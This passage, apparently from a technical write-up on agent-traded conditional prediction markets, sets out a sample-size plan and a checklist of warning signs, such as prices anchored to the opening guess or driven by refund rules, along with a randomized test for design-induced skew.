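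The design has 120 combinations. Maresca ran 100 markets for each combination to detect an effect of 0.7 points. The effects predicted here for unlikely conditions are much larger, so 20 markets per combination, or 2,400 in total, should be enough.

An operator should look for these signs of trouble:

- **The final price depends on the opening price.** Agents are stopping at the edges of a no-trade band. Interest, shared collateral or A-tokens should bring the two prices closer together.
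- **Nobody trades on the unlikely condition.** The price is then just the operator's own opening guess. The operator should publish the number of trades next to every conditional price, so that nobody mistakes the guess for a forecast.
- **The price follows the refund.** If A has a 10% chance, cutting a fixed refund from 50 cents to 30 lowers the fair price by 18 cents, although nobody's belief about B has changed.
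- **Combinations don't fit.** Separate market makers can cause this, but so can agents whose own answers are inconsistent.
- **Prices match the agents' beliefs, but both are wrong.** The agents are misreading the evidence or sharing an error, and a different contract won't help.
- **Prices jump to 1% or 99%.** Either the agents are overconfident, or the rule that turns beliefs into trades is faulty, or somebody else is covering their losses.

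In a live market, nobody knows the correct probability, but the operator can still test for skew. It can open two markets on the same question, with different opening prices or refund rules, and assign agents to them at random. If the two prices stay far apart on many questions, the market's design is affecting the answers.
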